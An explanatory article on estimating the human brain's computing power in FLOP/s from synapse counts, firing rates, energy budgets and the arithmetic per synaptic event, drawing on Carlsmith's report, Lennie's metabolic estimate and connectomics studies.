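# Estimating the Brain's Computing Power from Synapse Counts and Firing Rates

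## What does this kind of estimate measure?

An estimate of the brain's computing power measures how much arithmetic a digital computer would need to do each second to match what a human brain can do. The usual method is to multiply the number of connections between brain cells by the average rate at which signals reach them and by the arithmetic needed for each signal, then add an allowance for the cells' other work. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based well-known forecasts of artificial intelligence on when computer hardware would match the brain, and researchers still use estimates of the brain's computing power to judge what a given stock of computer chips could run.

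The fullest treatment is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than thirty experts, most of them in neuroscience. He calls the counting approach the mechanistic method because it estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Other methods scale up from a brain region whose work computers can already approximate, derive an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the physics of computation, or use the amount of communication within the brain, as the research project AI Impacts did in *Brain performance in TEPS*.

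### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that receive and send signals. A typical neuron has a main body, branching extensions called dendrites that receive signals from other neurons, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The far end of the axon splits into many branches. Each branch ends very close to another cell, usually at one of its dendrites, and this junction is called a synapse. Most neurons have between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives a whole-brain total of 100 to 1,000 trillion, or 10^14 to 10^15.

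The signal is electrical for most of its path. Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep ions such as sodium and potassium at different concentrations on its two sides, which creates a voltage across the membrane. If that voltage rises to a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This pulse is called a spike, or action potential. It travels down the axon to the synapses, where it lets calcium into the end of the axon branch. The calcium can trigger the release of a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, which drifts across a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the next neuron. This opens ion channels there, which slightly raises or lowers that neuron's voltage.

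A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, so a neuron with 5,000 outgoing synapses causes about 5,000 synaptic events each time it fires. Modellers usually reduce the effect of each event to a single number, the synaptic weight, which represents how strongly a spike at that synapse pushes the receiving neuron towards or away from firing. The receiving neuron combines thousands of these pushes, and the process that turns them into a spike or no spike is called the firing decision.

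The simple picture leaves out plasticity, the brief or lasting changes that activity causes in synapses and neurons. It also leaves out other kinds of signalling. Some neurons release chemicals that spread through the tissue and alter whole groups of cells, and some pass current directly to a neighbour through an electrical synapse. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may also take part in signalling.

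### Floating point operations

The unit of a computer's work is the floating point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating point numbers. The computer stores a floating point number as a few significant digits and an exponent, much like 6.02 × 10^23 in scientific notation. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations per second, so a job of 10^18 FLOPs takes 1,000 seconds on a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s.

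A figure in FLOP/s also depends on how many bits each number has, since shorter numbers need less circuitry. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) lists the peak rate of Nvidia's B200 chip as 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1.8 × 10^16 with 4-bit numbers. Brain estimates often omit the precision, which makes them ambiguous by a factor of perhaps four or eight, though this is small compared with the other uncertainties.

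Brains don't do floating point arithmetic, so, as Shiller points out, any estimate of their computing power in FLOP/s involves a rough translation. The translation can look odd, since multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes an enormous number of spikes, while a computer does it in one FLOP. Carlsmith therefore assumes only that a computer with enough FLOP/s could perform the same tasks as the brain, not that anything in the brain resembles a FLOP.

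### The formula

The whole method fits in one line:

**total FLOP/s = (synapses × mean spike rate × FLOPs per synaptic event) + firing decisions + learning + other signals**

The product in brackets is the computation needed for transmission at synapses. Multiplying the number of synapses by the mean number of spikes reaching each one per second gives synaptic events per second, and multiplying that by the FLOPs per event gives FLOP/s. Firing decisions have a separate term because the computation they need scales with the number of neurons, which is thousands of times smaller than the number of synapses, and because a model may have to update each neuron far more often than the neuron fires. The learning term covers the computation needed for plasticity. The last term covers the chemical, electrical and glial signals that the first three leave out.

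As an example, take 3 × 10^14 synapses, a mean rate of 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOPs per synaptic event. These are round numbers from within the ranges that Carlsmith considers. Then:

- 3 × 10^14 synapses × 0.3 spikes per second = 9 × 10^13 synaptic events per second
- 9 × 10^13 events per second × 10 FLOPs per event = 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 10^15

Including the other terms raises the estimate. If modeling one neuron's firing takes 10^4 FLOP/s, modeling 86 billion neurons takes 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If learning takes another 10 FLOPs per synaptic event, it adds 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the same amount as transmission. If the other signals add a negligible amount, the total is about 2.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, three times the figure for transmission alone.

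A factor of three is modest in this subject, where most arguments are about factors of ten. Adding terms of similar size raises the total slowly, but errors within the product multiply, so if each of its three factors is ten times too low, the answer is a thousand times too low. Taking the bottom of Carlsmith's range for every factor (10^14 synapses, 0.1 spikes per second, 1 FLOP) gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and taking the top (10^15, 1 and 100) gives 10^17. An added term can also dominate, but only if it is much larger than the product, as it would be if reproducing each neuron's firing took a very elaborate model.

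Strictly, the "mean spike rate" in the formula should be a mean over synapses. A synapse receives a spike whenever its upstream neuron fires, so a neuron with 10,000 outgoing synapses should count ten times as much as one with 1,000. Estimates usually use the mean firing rate of neurons instead, which gives the right answer as long as neurons with many outgoing synapses do not fire systematically more or less than the rest.

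### Why count signals between cells?

A living neuron builds and breaks down proteins, burns sugar, repairs its membrane and moves material along its axon. Simulating every molecule involved would take vastly more than 10^17 FLOP/s. The formula leaves out nearly all of this chemistry, and that omission needs to be justified.

Carlsmith's reason, which he first heard from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, is that a process inside a neuron can affect how well the brain performs a task only by changing the signals that neuron sends to other cells. If it never changes those signals, the rest of the brain carries on as before. So a model that receives the same signals as the neuron and sends the same signals in response can replace it, whatever the model omits about the neuron's interior. A model that does this for every cell that contributes to performance can do what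 the brain does.

The argument is a persuasive reason to leave out some detail, but it doesn't establish how much. The rule that connects a neuron's inputs to its outputs might be simple, or it might be so intricate that even the model that needs the least computation has to simulate much of the cell's chemistry. A molecular change that has no effect on today's spikes may also alter next week's, so the estimate has to count learning separately. It also has to include signals other than spikes.

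The same argument also applies to whole patches of brain tissue. A patch affects performance only through its output to the rest of the brain and body, so a model that got that output right could skip the individual neurons. Neurons are noisy and partly redundant, and Carlsmith thinks it plausible that matching the brain's performance doesn't require modelling each one. If so, the formula gives too high a figure even if every number in it is correct.

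Direct measurement cannot settle the matter yet. Neuroscientists cannot record activity at all of a neuron's synapses at once in a living brain, so they cannot compare the neuron's inputs with its output. Even full access might not be enough. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscientific analyses to a simulation of the 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers, in which they could observe and alter everything. They found interesting structure in the data but no useful description of how the chip processes information.

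Experts' views on how much biological detail is required depend a lot on where they start. Some of those Carlsmith interviewed start with simple models that have had some success and want a positive reason before adding anything. Others start with the full biological complexity and want a positive reason before leaving any of it out. The evidence is usually too thin to move either group from its starting point, so two well-informed people can agree on every experiment and still reach estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude.

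### Enough, the minimum and the "equivalent"

Suppose the formula gives 10^15 FLOP/s and its modelling assumptions are sound. This means only that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could perform the brain's tasks with the right software.

Carlsmith uses a bridge to illustrate the difference between a sufficient amount of computing power and the minimum. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge over a river can count the bricks in one that already crosses it. If the count is 100,000, they know that 100,000 is enough, but a better design might use half as many. Similarly, the brain is one system that performs these tasks, and evolution built it under constraints (on energy, on volume, on what could grow from an embryo) that a programmer does not share. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers at the time, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close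 to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, the sufficient figure and the minimum are closer together than the analogy suggests, though Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

The "FLOP/s equivalent of the brain" has no definite value until someone says what the comparison is for. Asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to has the same problem, although it makes sense to ask how many bricks would do the same job. The brain's equivalent could mean the least arithmetic that would match its performance by any method, the least that would match it in a suitably brain-like way, or the amount that the first human-built systems to match it will use. These may be very different numbers.

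Most people probably have the brain-like version in mind, but it is hard to define. Carlsmith illustrates this with the 6502 chip, this time running the game Donkey Kong. To play the game the way the 6502 does, one could simulate every transistor, simulate only the logic gates, or replace the circuits that add numbers with different circuits that give the same sums. Each is a faithful copy at one level of description, and each takes a different amount of arithmetic. Simulating a modern AI chip transistor by transistor would take many more FLOP/s than the chip itself performs. The FLOP/s needed for a very detailed simulation of the brain might overstate the brain's capacity for the same reason.

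Some authors treat the estimate as a convention. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on measuring a civilisation's total computation, sets one "brain-equivalent" at 10^16 FLOP/s as a reference unit and does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a human mind. The convention is harmless as long as readers remember that. Shiller relies more heavily on the number when he divides projected chip capacity by Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s to estimate how many human-sized minds the chips could run. If a mind needs much less than 10^15 FLOP/s, his result is too low.

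Performance here means turning inputs into outputs. Carlsmith's examples include reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and writing a competent review of it within a week. The estimate does not cover whether a computer that did so would be conscious or have moral standing.

The condition about software is also hard to meet. A computer could match the brain's estimated FLOP/s years before anyone found a program that made good use of them. In machine learning, developers get the software by training, which takes far more computation than running the result. Carlsmith mentions the image classifier ResNet-152, which needs about 10^10 FLOPs to classify a picture and needed about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

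The estimate also idealises the hardware. Arithmetic units can only work if the machine stores their numbers and delivers them in time, so Carlsmith assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep every unit busy. He adds that neither can be absurdly large, because a machine with unlimited memory could look up a stored answer for every possible input and do almost no arithmetic. Sufficient memory and bandwidth is a strong assumption for real machines. In the worked example above, storing the synaptic weights at one byte each takes 300 terabytes, and fetching one weight for each synaptic event means moving 90 terabytes every second. A computer can perform more than 10^15 FLOP/s and still have far less memory and bandwidth than this.

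## How many spikes arrive at synapses each second?

Carlsmith puts the number of synaptic events in the whole brain at 10^13 to 10^15 per second. This figure is the number of synapses multiplied by the mean spike rate, and nobody has directly measured either across a whole human brain. Researchers count synapses in small tissue samples and scale up. They infer the mean spike rate partly from recordings, many of them in animals, and partly from how much energy is available to the brain.

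### Neurons

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study by Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, who reported 86.1 ± 8.1 billion. Their method, the isotropic fractionator, turns brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei. According to Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons*, Herculano-Houzel adds an antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not in glia. A second, fluorescent antibody makes those nuclei glow green. She then shakes the suspension to spread the nuclei evenly, counts the green ones in several small samples and scales up to the full volume.

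The study covered the brains of four men, and the 8.1 billion is the standard deviation among them, not the uncertainty in the average. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked out the four counts from the published summary (78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion) and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study he could find used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84, and its average was 67.3 billion. He found that none of the differences in age, sex, brain weight or laboratory procedure satisfactorily explained the gap. NeuN is also an imperfect marker, since some types of neuron lack it.

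Roberto Lent, whose group did the second study, still defends the usual figure. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025), he responds to criticism of the small samples by noting how hard it is to do post-mortem research on human brains, though he too recommends using the number with caution. The dispute hardly matters for an estimate in FLOP/s, because replacing 86 billion with 67 billion lowers the result by about a fifth, while the number of synapses per neuron is uncertain by a factor of ten.

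### Synapses

The usual range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses counts each synapse once, although each has both a sending and a receiving neuron. Some published averages add a neuron's incoming and outgoing synapses together, which doubles the number per neuron. AI Impacts, for example, gives 3,600 to 6,400 connections per neuron. Multiplying by its round figure of 10^11 neurons and halving the result to count each synapse once gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses.

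Synapses are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so counting them takes an electron microscope, and they begin to decay soon after death. Researchers typically image a series of thin slices, stack the images into a three-dimensional block, and count the synapses inside a frame of known volume. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* (2025), a study of the human entorhinal cortex, used 63 blocks with a combined volume of only 28,476 cubic micrometres, about one 35,000th of a cubic millimetre. It found 1,345 synapses in 2,585 cubic micrometres of the outermost layer, or 5.2 × 10^8 per cubic millimetre. The blocks came from the tissue between cell bodies and blood vessels, so multiplying the synapse density by the full volume of the cortex would overestimate the total.

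Other estimates of synapse density in human cortex vary widely. *Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain* (2026) gives 3.3 to 4.7 × 10^8 per cubic millimetre for people with a certain type of deposit in their brain tissue. In *Ultrastructural sublaminar-specific diversity of excitatory synaptic boutons in layer 1*, Rollenhagen, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) found 5.3 × 10^8 in the top layer of the temporal cortex. They compare this with earlier results of 3.9 × 10^8 for the fifth layer, 5 × 10^7 for the sixth and 2.4 × 10^6 for the fourth, and suggest that sex, age and counting methods may explain the differences. A real 200-fold difference between layers is hard to believe, particularly as the entorhinal study found no difference in density between layers.

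Some studies count only spines, the small knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses form. These counts miss spines that point towards or away from the viewer. *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration* (2026), a modelling paper, estimates that the true number of spines is about three times the count.

Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) reconstructed a much larger block of human cortex, 1.05 cubic millimetres in volume, in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. Surgeons had removed the tissue from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. Software detected 149.9 million synapses. Manual checks showed that it missed 11% of excitatory and 35% of inhibitory synapses, and correcting for these misses alone would raise the count to about 184 million. The team's corrected total,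 which also accounts for false detections and misclassified synapses, is 152.8 million. Both totals imply a density below 2 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre, compared with a widely used older value of 7 × 10^8.

Scaling the corrected density up to a cortex of 475,000 cubic millimetres gives about 7 × 10^13 synapses. But the same scaling gives only 7.6 billion neurons, and *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024), a review, estimates that the human cortex has 12 to 16 billion. The sample is therefore probably sparser than average, perhaps partly because it includes some white matter, which consists mostly of axons. This should affect the ratio of synapses to neurons less. Multiplying the sample's ratio of about 9,500 to one by 12 to 16 billion neurons gives 1.1 to 1.5 × 10^14 synapses in the cortex.

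This result favours a whole-brain total nearer 10^14 than 10^15, unless the rest of the brain has several times as many synapses as the cortex. But it comes from a single patient, and Shapson-Coe and colleagues cannot rule out that long-term epilepsy or its treatment altered the tissue. Imaging a whole cortex would resolve the uncertainty but is far from feasible. This sample produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole cortex at the same resolution would produce more than 600,000 petabytes. According to *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024), imaging a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex took five microscopes almost six months.

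### Recorded firing rates

Over long periods, neurons in living brains fire at rates much lower than their peaks. Carlsmith gives a range of 0.01 to 10 spikes per second for most recordings, and nearly all the rat neurons that Barth and Poulet listed in a 2012 review fired at less than 10. By comparison, neurons in a monkey performing a task can briefly reach 100 spikes per second, and some cells in slices of human cortex have averaged 338 at their maximum.

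The formula uses the mean of these rates, and their distribution is skewed because many neurons rarely fire and a few fire often. Suppose 90 out of 100 neurons fire at 0.1 spikes per second and the other ten fire at 5. The mean is 0.59, almost six times the rate of a typical neuron, and the ten faster neurons produce most of the spikes. A researcher who recorded only those ten would report a mean of 5.

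Traditional recordings probably overrepresent active neurons. The electrode sits outside the cells and detects a neuron by its spikes, so it easily misses one that stays quiet during the experiment. Drawing on methods that don't select for activity, Barth and Poulet concluded that traditional recordings may be strongly biased towards the most active cells. Shoham and colleagues argued in 2005 that some brain areas contain large populations of "silent" neurons, which fire very rarely, and cited an estimate that these make up more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex. They noted exceptions, including interneurons, which mostly inhibit their neighbours, and the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum.

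The neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted tended to use averages of 1 to 10 spikes per second. Anthony Zador used 1 and Konrad Kording used about 10. Carlsmith gives more weight to an estimate based on the brain's energy supply, which doesn't depend on which cells electrodes happen to record.

### The energy limit on firing

Each spike lets ions flow across membranes, and pumping them back uses ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated how much ATP one spike uses and how much the human neocortex has available for spikes, then divided the second by the first to get the number of spikes the neocortex can sustain.

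To estimate the energy used by a spike, he started from a detailed analysis of rat neurons by David Attwell and Simon Laughlin and scaled it up, because human cortical neurons have longer branches and more synapses. He assumed that an average human neuron makes 17,500 synapses, that half of them fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives, and that its axon runs for 100 millimetres within the cortex. On those assumptions, one spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP. The currents it sets off in receiving neurons account for 52% of this, and its passage along the axon accounts for another 33%. Most of the rest is used to spread the spike into the neuron's own dendrites and to release and recycle transmitter.

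The supply side goes as follows:

- The neocortex weighs about 475 grams and uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP molecules per glucose molecule, that yields 3.4 × 10^21 ATP per minute.
- Blocking the pumps that exchange sodium for potassium cuts the tissue's energy use by about half, so these pumps use about 1.7 × 10^21.
- Keeping neurons and glia at their resting voltage, with no spikes at all, takes 1.3 × 10^21 of that.
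- This leaves 3.9 × 10^20 per minute, or 6.5 × 10^18 per second, for reversing the ion flows that spikes cause.
- Reversing the sodium and potassium flows from one spike takes 2.2 × 10^9 ATP, so the neocortex can afford about 3 × 10^9 spikes per second.
- Shared among 19 billion neurons, that comes to 0.16 spikes per second each, or one spike every six seconds.

The estimate is most sensitive to the subtraction in the fourth step. The energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either changes the result a lot. Published values for the pumps' share of energy use range from 40% to 60%. At 40% the firing rate falls to 0.02 spikes per second, and at 60% it rises to 0.30. The highest published glucose figure, 0.60, raises it to 0.51. Other assumptions matter less. If synapses fail 20% of the time instead of 50%, the firing rate is 0.12, and if they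 fail 80% of the time, it is 0.24.

Lennie also combined several generous assumptions: less reliable synapses, some insulated axons, thicker axons and dendrites, more glucose, and a larger share of energy for the pumps. Together these gave a rate of 0.94 spikes per second. He did not treat this as a strict maximum, but much higher averages are implausible. With his central values, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would make the neocortex alone use more energy than the entire brain normally does, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Even with the generous values, the neocortex would exceed the brain's normal consumption at 3.1. The brain's total energy use also doesn't change with normal variations in mental activity, so no extra energy is available for hard thinking.

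A spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in human cortex as in rat cortex, while human cortex uses only a third as much glucose per gram, which suggests that average rates recorded in rats are a poor guide to people. The visual cortex gives a rough check on how high the average can go in a busy region. Its glucose use rises by about half when a person goes from darkness or closed eyes to a rich, flickering scene. If its neurons were silent beforehand, the extra energy would support an average of 0.8 spikes per second. If they were already firing at 3 spikes per second, a rate that Lennie's colleagues had recorded in lightly anaesthetised monkeys, it would bring them to about 5. Lennie thinks the lower figure is more likely, because spontaneously active cells are easy to find with electrodes and so are over-represented in recordings.

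Some of Lennie's inputs now look doubtful. The more recent count of 12 to 16 billion cortical neurons is below his 19 billion, but he found that even halving the density of neurons would raise the rate only to 0.23 spikes per second. The energy needed to produce a spike also differs between neurons. *Metabolic cost as a unifying principle* (2010) explains that the most energy-efficient combination of ion channels depends on how often the neuron typically fires and how quickly its channels open and close. This affects the roughly two-fifths of a spike's energy that is used to carry it through the neuron itself. Even if that part took no energy, the rest of Lennie's calculation would give only about 0.28 spikes per second. The larger uncertainty is how much energy is left over for spikes.

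The calculation covers only the neocortex, which accounts for about 44% of the brain's energy use and a minority of its neurons, so applying its result to the whole brain is an extrapolation. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second for the whole brain, partly because Lennie regards 0.94 as an overestimate. AI Impacts uses 0.1 to 2, and in *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) it judges that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one spike per second.

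### Synaptic events per second

The table shows the product of the two factors. Lennie did not calculate synaptic events, so his row is the product of his synapse density, cortical volume and firing rate.

| Source of the values | Synapses | Spikes per second | Synaptic events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.1 to 1 | 10^13 to 10^15 |
| AI Impacts | 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 | 0.1 to 2 | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 |
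| Lennie, neocortex only | 3.3 × 10^14 | 0.16 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Carlsmith's synapses at an older firing rate | 10^14 to 10^15 | 100 | 10^16 to 10^17 |

AI Impacts uses the same product as its measure of communication. Its range is narrower than Carlsmith's, mainly because it uses a narrower range for the number of synapses. Both ranges have a midpoint of about 10^14 events per second on a logarithmic scale. Both estimates rely on Lennie for the firing rate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

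The last row uses about 100 spikes per second, the rate in many older estimates, including one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998. A cortical neuron can fire that fast in a burst, but an average of 100 would raise the neocortex's energy use to 79 times its normal level, which is about 35 times what the whole brain uses. Replacing 100 with a rate between 0.1 and 1 lowers an estimate by a factor of 100 to 1,000, regardless of the assumptions about what happens at a synapse. Carlsmith considers an average of 10 spikes per second more plausible than 100, although Lennie's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more. An average of 10 would raise the top of the range to 10^16 events per second.

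### Busy neurons and well-connected neurons

All these estimates use the mean firing rate of neurons, which introduces an error if firing rate and number of outgoing synapses are correlated. With N neurons, rates r and outgoing synapses k, the exact total, which sums each neuron's rate times its outgoing synapses, is:

**synaptic events per second = N × (mean r × mean k + covariance of r and k)**

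The covariance is positive if well-connected neurons tend to fire faster and negative if they tend to fire more slowly. Suppose half the neurons in a brain have 1,000 outgoing synapses and half have 9,000, while half fire at 0.1 spikes per second and half at 0.9. Multiplying the averages gives 5,000 × 0.5, or 2,500 events per second per neuron. The true figure is 4,100 if the well-connected neurons are the fast ones and 900 if they are the slow ones, a 4.6-fold difference with the same averages.

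AI Impacts assumed that any link between a neuron's firing rate and its number of outgoing synapses has little effect on the total, and noted that someone should investigate it. Interneurons allow a partial check because they are among the cells that stay active where many others are silent. In the block of cortex that Shapson-Coe and colleagues reconstructed, interneurons were 29% of the neurons, and inhibitory synapses, which mostly come from interneurons, were 33% of the synapses. By these figures, interneurons have about as many outgoing synapses as other neurons, so their faster firing would hardly affect the calculation. But Rollenhagen and colleagues found that only 10 to 15% of synapses in the same part of the cortex were inhibitory. In that case, interneurons have fewer outgoing synapses than average, and multiplying the averages overstates the total. Neither comparison covers differences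 among excitatory neurons, which are the majority.

### One energy budget for both factors

The number of synapses and the firing rate also constrain each other, because both draw on the same energy supply. About half the energy used by a spike goes to the currents at receiving synapses, so a neuron with more synapses uses more energy per spike and can fire less often on the same supply. Carlsmith suggests that 10,000 synapses per neuron may be incompatible with the higher average firing rates for this reason, but he treats the two ranges as independent.

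Lennie estimates that reversing the ion flows from one spike takes 2.2 × 10^9 ATP, of which about 1.2 × 10^9 is used for currents at 17,500 synapses. Doubling the number of synapses while leaving other energy uses unchanged raises the total to 3.4 × 10^9. The firing rate the energy supply can sustain then falls from 0.16 to 0.10 spikes per second, so synaptic events increase by only 29%. Halving the number of synapses raises the rate to 0.22 and lowers events by 31%. A fourfold change in the number of synapses therefore changes synaptic events by less than a factor of two. The real effect may be smaller, since extra synapses probably need extra axon to reach them.

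The top of Carlsmith's range, which combines 10^15 synapses with one spike per second, is less likely than either number on its own. Lennie's generous assumptions allow about 3 × 10^14 synaptic events per second in the neocortex. If the rest of the brain supports as many events per unit of energy, the whole brain could sustain about 7 × 10^14. His central values give 1.2 × 10^14 for the whole brain.

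## How much computation does one spike at a synapse call for?

The human brain has about 10^14 synaptic events each second, so every FLOP needed to model one event adds about 10^14 FLOP/s to the estimate. Carlsmith uses a range of 1 to 100 FLOPs per event. One FLOP is enough for the simplest model of a synapse, and the higher figures allow for chemistry left out of that model.

### The case for one FLOP

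Spikes are all or nothing, and one spike from a neuron is much like the next, so the synapse receives only the information that a spike has arrived. In the simplest model, the receiving neuron's voltage changes by the synaptic weight, which is positive for an excitatory synapse and negative for an inhibitory one. This takes one addition, or one FLOP. For example, if the voltage is 3 millivolts above its resting level and a spike arrives at a synapse with a weight of 0.2 millivolts, the voltage rises to 3.2 millivolts above resting level.

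Dario Amodei suggested this model to Carlsmith, and it is close to common practice. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann, September 5, 2019* (2019), Druckmann, a Stanford neurobiologist, says most people think a single synaptic weight can represent a spike's immediate effect, if plasticity is set aside. Anthony Zador's rough estimate for the cortex also amounts to one FLOP per event. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019* (2019), he multiplies 10^10 neurons by 10^3 connections each and about one spike per second to get 10^13 FLOP/s.

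Other estimates use two FLOPs, because they multiply the weight by the incoming signal before adding the result. The multiplication is unnecessary for individual spikes, since the signal is either 1 or 0. It is necessary when the signal can take other values, as in most artificial neural networks, where each unit's output is a number loosely comparable to a firing rate. But one rate can represent several spikes. If a neuron fires ten times in the interval that the rate covers, two FLOPs replace ten additions, which comes to 0.2 FLOPs per spike. This saves arithmetic only if neurons fire often enough. At average rates below one spike per second, most neurons are silent in any short interval, and a program that multiplies all those zeros may do more arithmetic than one that adds a weight for each spike.

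Two FLOPs may also be the fairer figure for comparing the brain with AI chips. These chips typically multiply and add in one step, which their makers count as two FLOPs. A program that only adds therefore gets at most half the advertised rate.

### Precision

An addition takes less computation if the numbers have fewer digits, so it matters how precisely the brain sets its synaptic weights. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated this precision in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, using electron microscope images of the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. They looked for places where one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes and belong to the same receiving neuron, so if activity determines a synapse's strength, the two should be equally strong. Any difference between them indicates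 how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength.

The team compared the volumes of the spine heads, which correlate closely with synaptic strength. In 17 pairs from three animals, the two heads were nearly the same size, typically varying by 8.3% around their mean. Across all the spines, the largest head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. An ideal observer could distinguish about 26 sizes in that range with 69% accuracy, and specifying one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits. Requiring 76% accuracy reduces this to 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

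Bartol and colleagues treat 4.7 bits as a minimum, though it rests on a few pairs in one region of the rat brain. Most of the other estimates Carlsmith cites are lower. They include 0.25, 1 and 3 to 5 bits, and one paper argues that some synapses may have only two distinguishable strengths. He also cites Christof Koch, who doubted in 1999 that noise leaves more than about 100 distinguishable levels in a neuron's voltage, or between 6 and 7 bits.

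Eight bits allow 256 levels, which is more than any of these estimates requires, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. But adding up inputs in 8 bits can lose the small ones. If 256 levels cover a range of 50 millivolts, each level is about 0.2 millivolts wide. A synapse's contribution of 0.05 millivolts would then round to zero every time, even if hundreds of similar synapses received spikes together. A program can avoid this by storing the weights in 8 bits and the running total in 16.

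### Random release

Many of the spikes that reach a synapse have no effect on the receiving neuron. The end of the axon branch stores neurotransmitter in small packets called vesicles, and the chance that an arriving spike releases one ranges from less than 10% at some release sites to more than 90% at others. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* (2019), De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, says that only about 20% of spikes trigger any release. He adds that nobody has fully explained this and that neural network models almost never include it.

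Including random vesicle release would take little computation if each release were an independent random event. The program would draw a random number between 0 and 1 and add the synapse's weight only if the number was smaller than its release probability. A simple random number generator takes about six operations on bits, so an event would take about eight operations instead of one. If a synapse has several release sites, the number of vesicles released follows a binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible total when the sites release independently. The program still needs only one random number, because it can look up the result in a short table. Paul Christiano also told Carlsmith that he expected this kind of sampling to take little computation.

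A model might not need the randomness, since multiplying each weight by its release probability in advance gives the same average effect. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, leaves it out. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019), he says that nearly everything his models do also works with random synapses, but requires more of them. This suggests that the noise doesn't help his models, although the brain may do things that they don't. Carlsmith suspects that the brain uses unreliable synapses largely to save resources, because a more reliable synapse needs more release sites.

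Random release also affects the argument about precision. With a release probability of 20%, the effect of one spike has a standard deviation twice as large as its mean. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes a synapse would have to average over to reach the precision they observed:

**number of spikes = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)**

Here p is the release probability and 0.083 is the 8.3% variation. For p = 0.2 this gives 581 spikes, which takes about ten minutes at one spike per second and about an hour at Lennie's average of 0.16. So the 4.7 bits describe a strength that builds up over many minutes. The effect of any single spike is far noisier, which is another reason to think a model can use low-precision numbers.

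De Schutter considers it an open question whether a simple distribution would capture the randomness of release or whether the brain controls that randomness in more complex ways. Maass and Zador (1999) analysed one possibility, a synapse whose release probability changes over time. Abbott and Regehr (2004) note that the effect of a signal at a synapse can vary enormously with recent activity. To model this, a program has to store something about each synapse's recent history and calculate a new probability whenever a spike arrives. If that history consists of two exponentially decaying quantities, and each exponential takes ten FLOPs to compute, each spike at a synapse might take 30 or 40 FLOPs. These changes are a form of plasticity, so they fall under learning in the formula, but an estimate has to include them somewhere.

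### The time course of the response

In a real synapse, the receiving neuron's voltage changes gradually. The ion channels that the neurotransmitter opens take time to close, so the synaptic conductance (how easily ions flow in) rises and then decays. This can affect whether the neuron fires, because two spikes whose effects overlap may bring it to its threshold when the same two spikes, further apart, would not.

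Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer known for analogue circuits inspired by biology, included this time course in an estimate he published in 2010. He treated each synapse as a filter, meaning a rule that turns a brief input into a response spread over time. The response lasts 20 milliseconds, and he assumed that computing it takes at least 40 FLOPs. Carlsmith isn't sure exactly what the 40 FLOPs represent, but two FLOPs for each of the 20 milliseconds would give that number. The calculation then goes as follows:

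- 1 FLOP for the synaptic weight, 40 for the filter and 10 for learning come to about 50 FLOPs per synaptic event.
- 2.4 × 10^14 synapses receiving 5 spikes per second would have 1.2 × 10^15 events per second.
- 1.2 × 10^15 events per second × 50 FLOPs per event = 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is Sarpeshkar's total.

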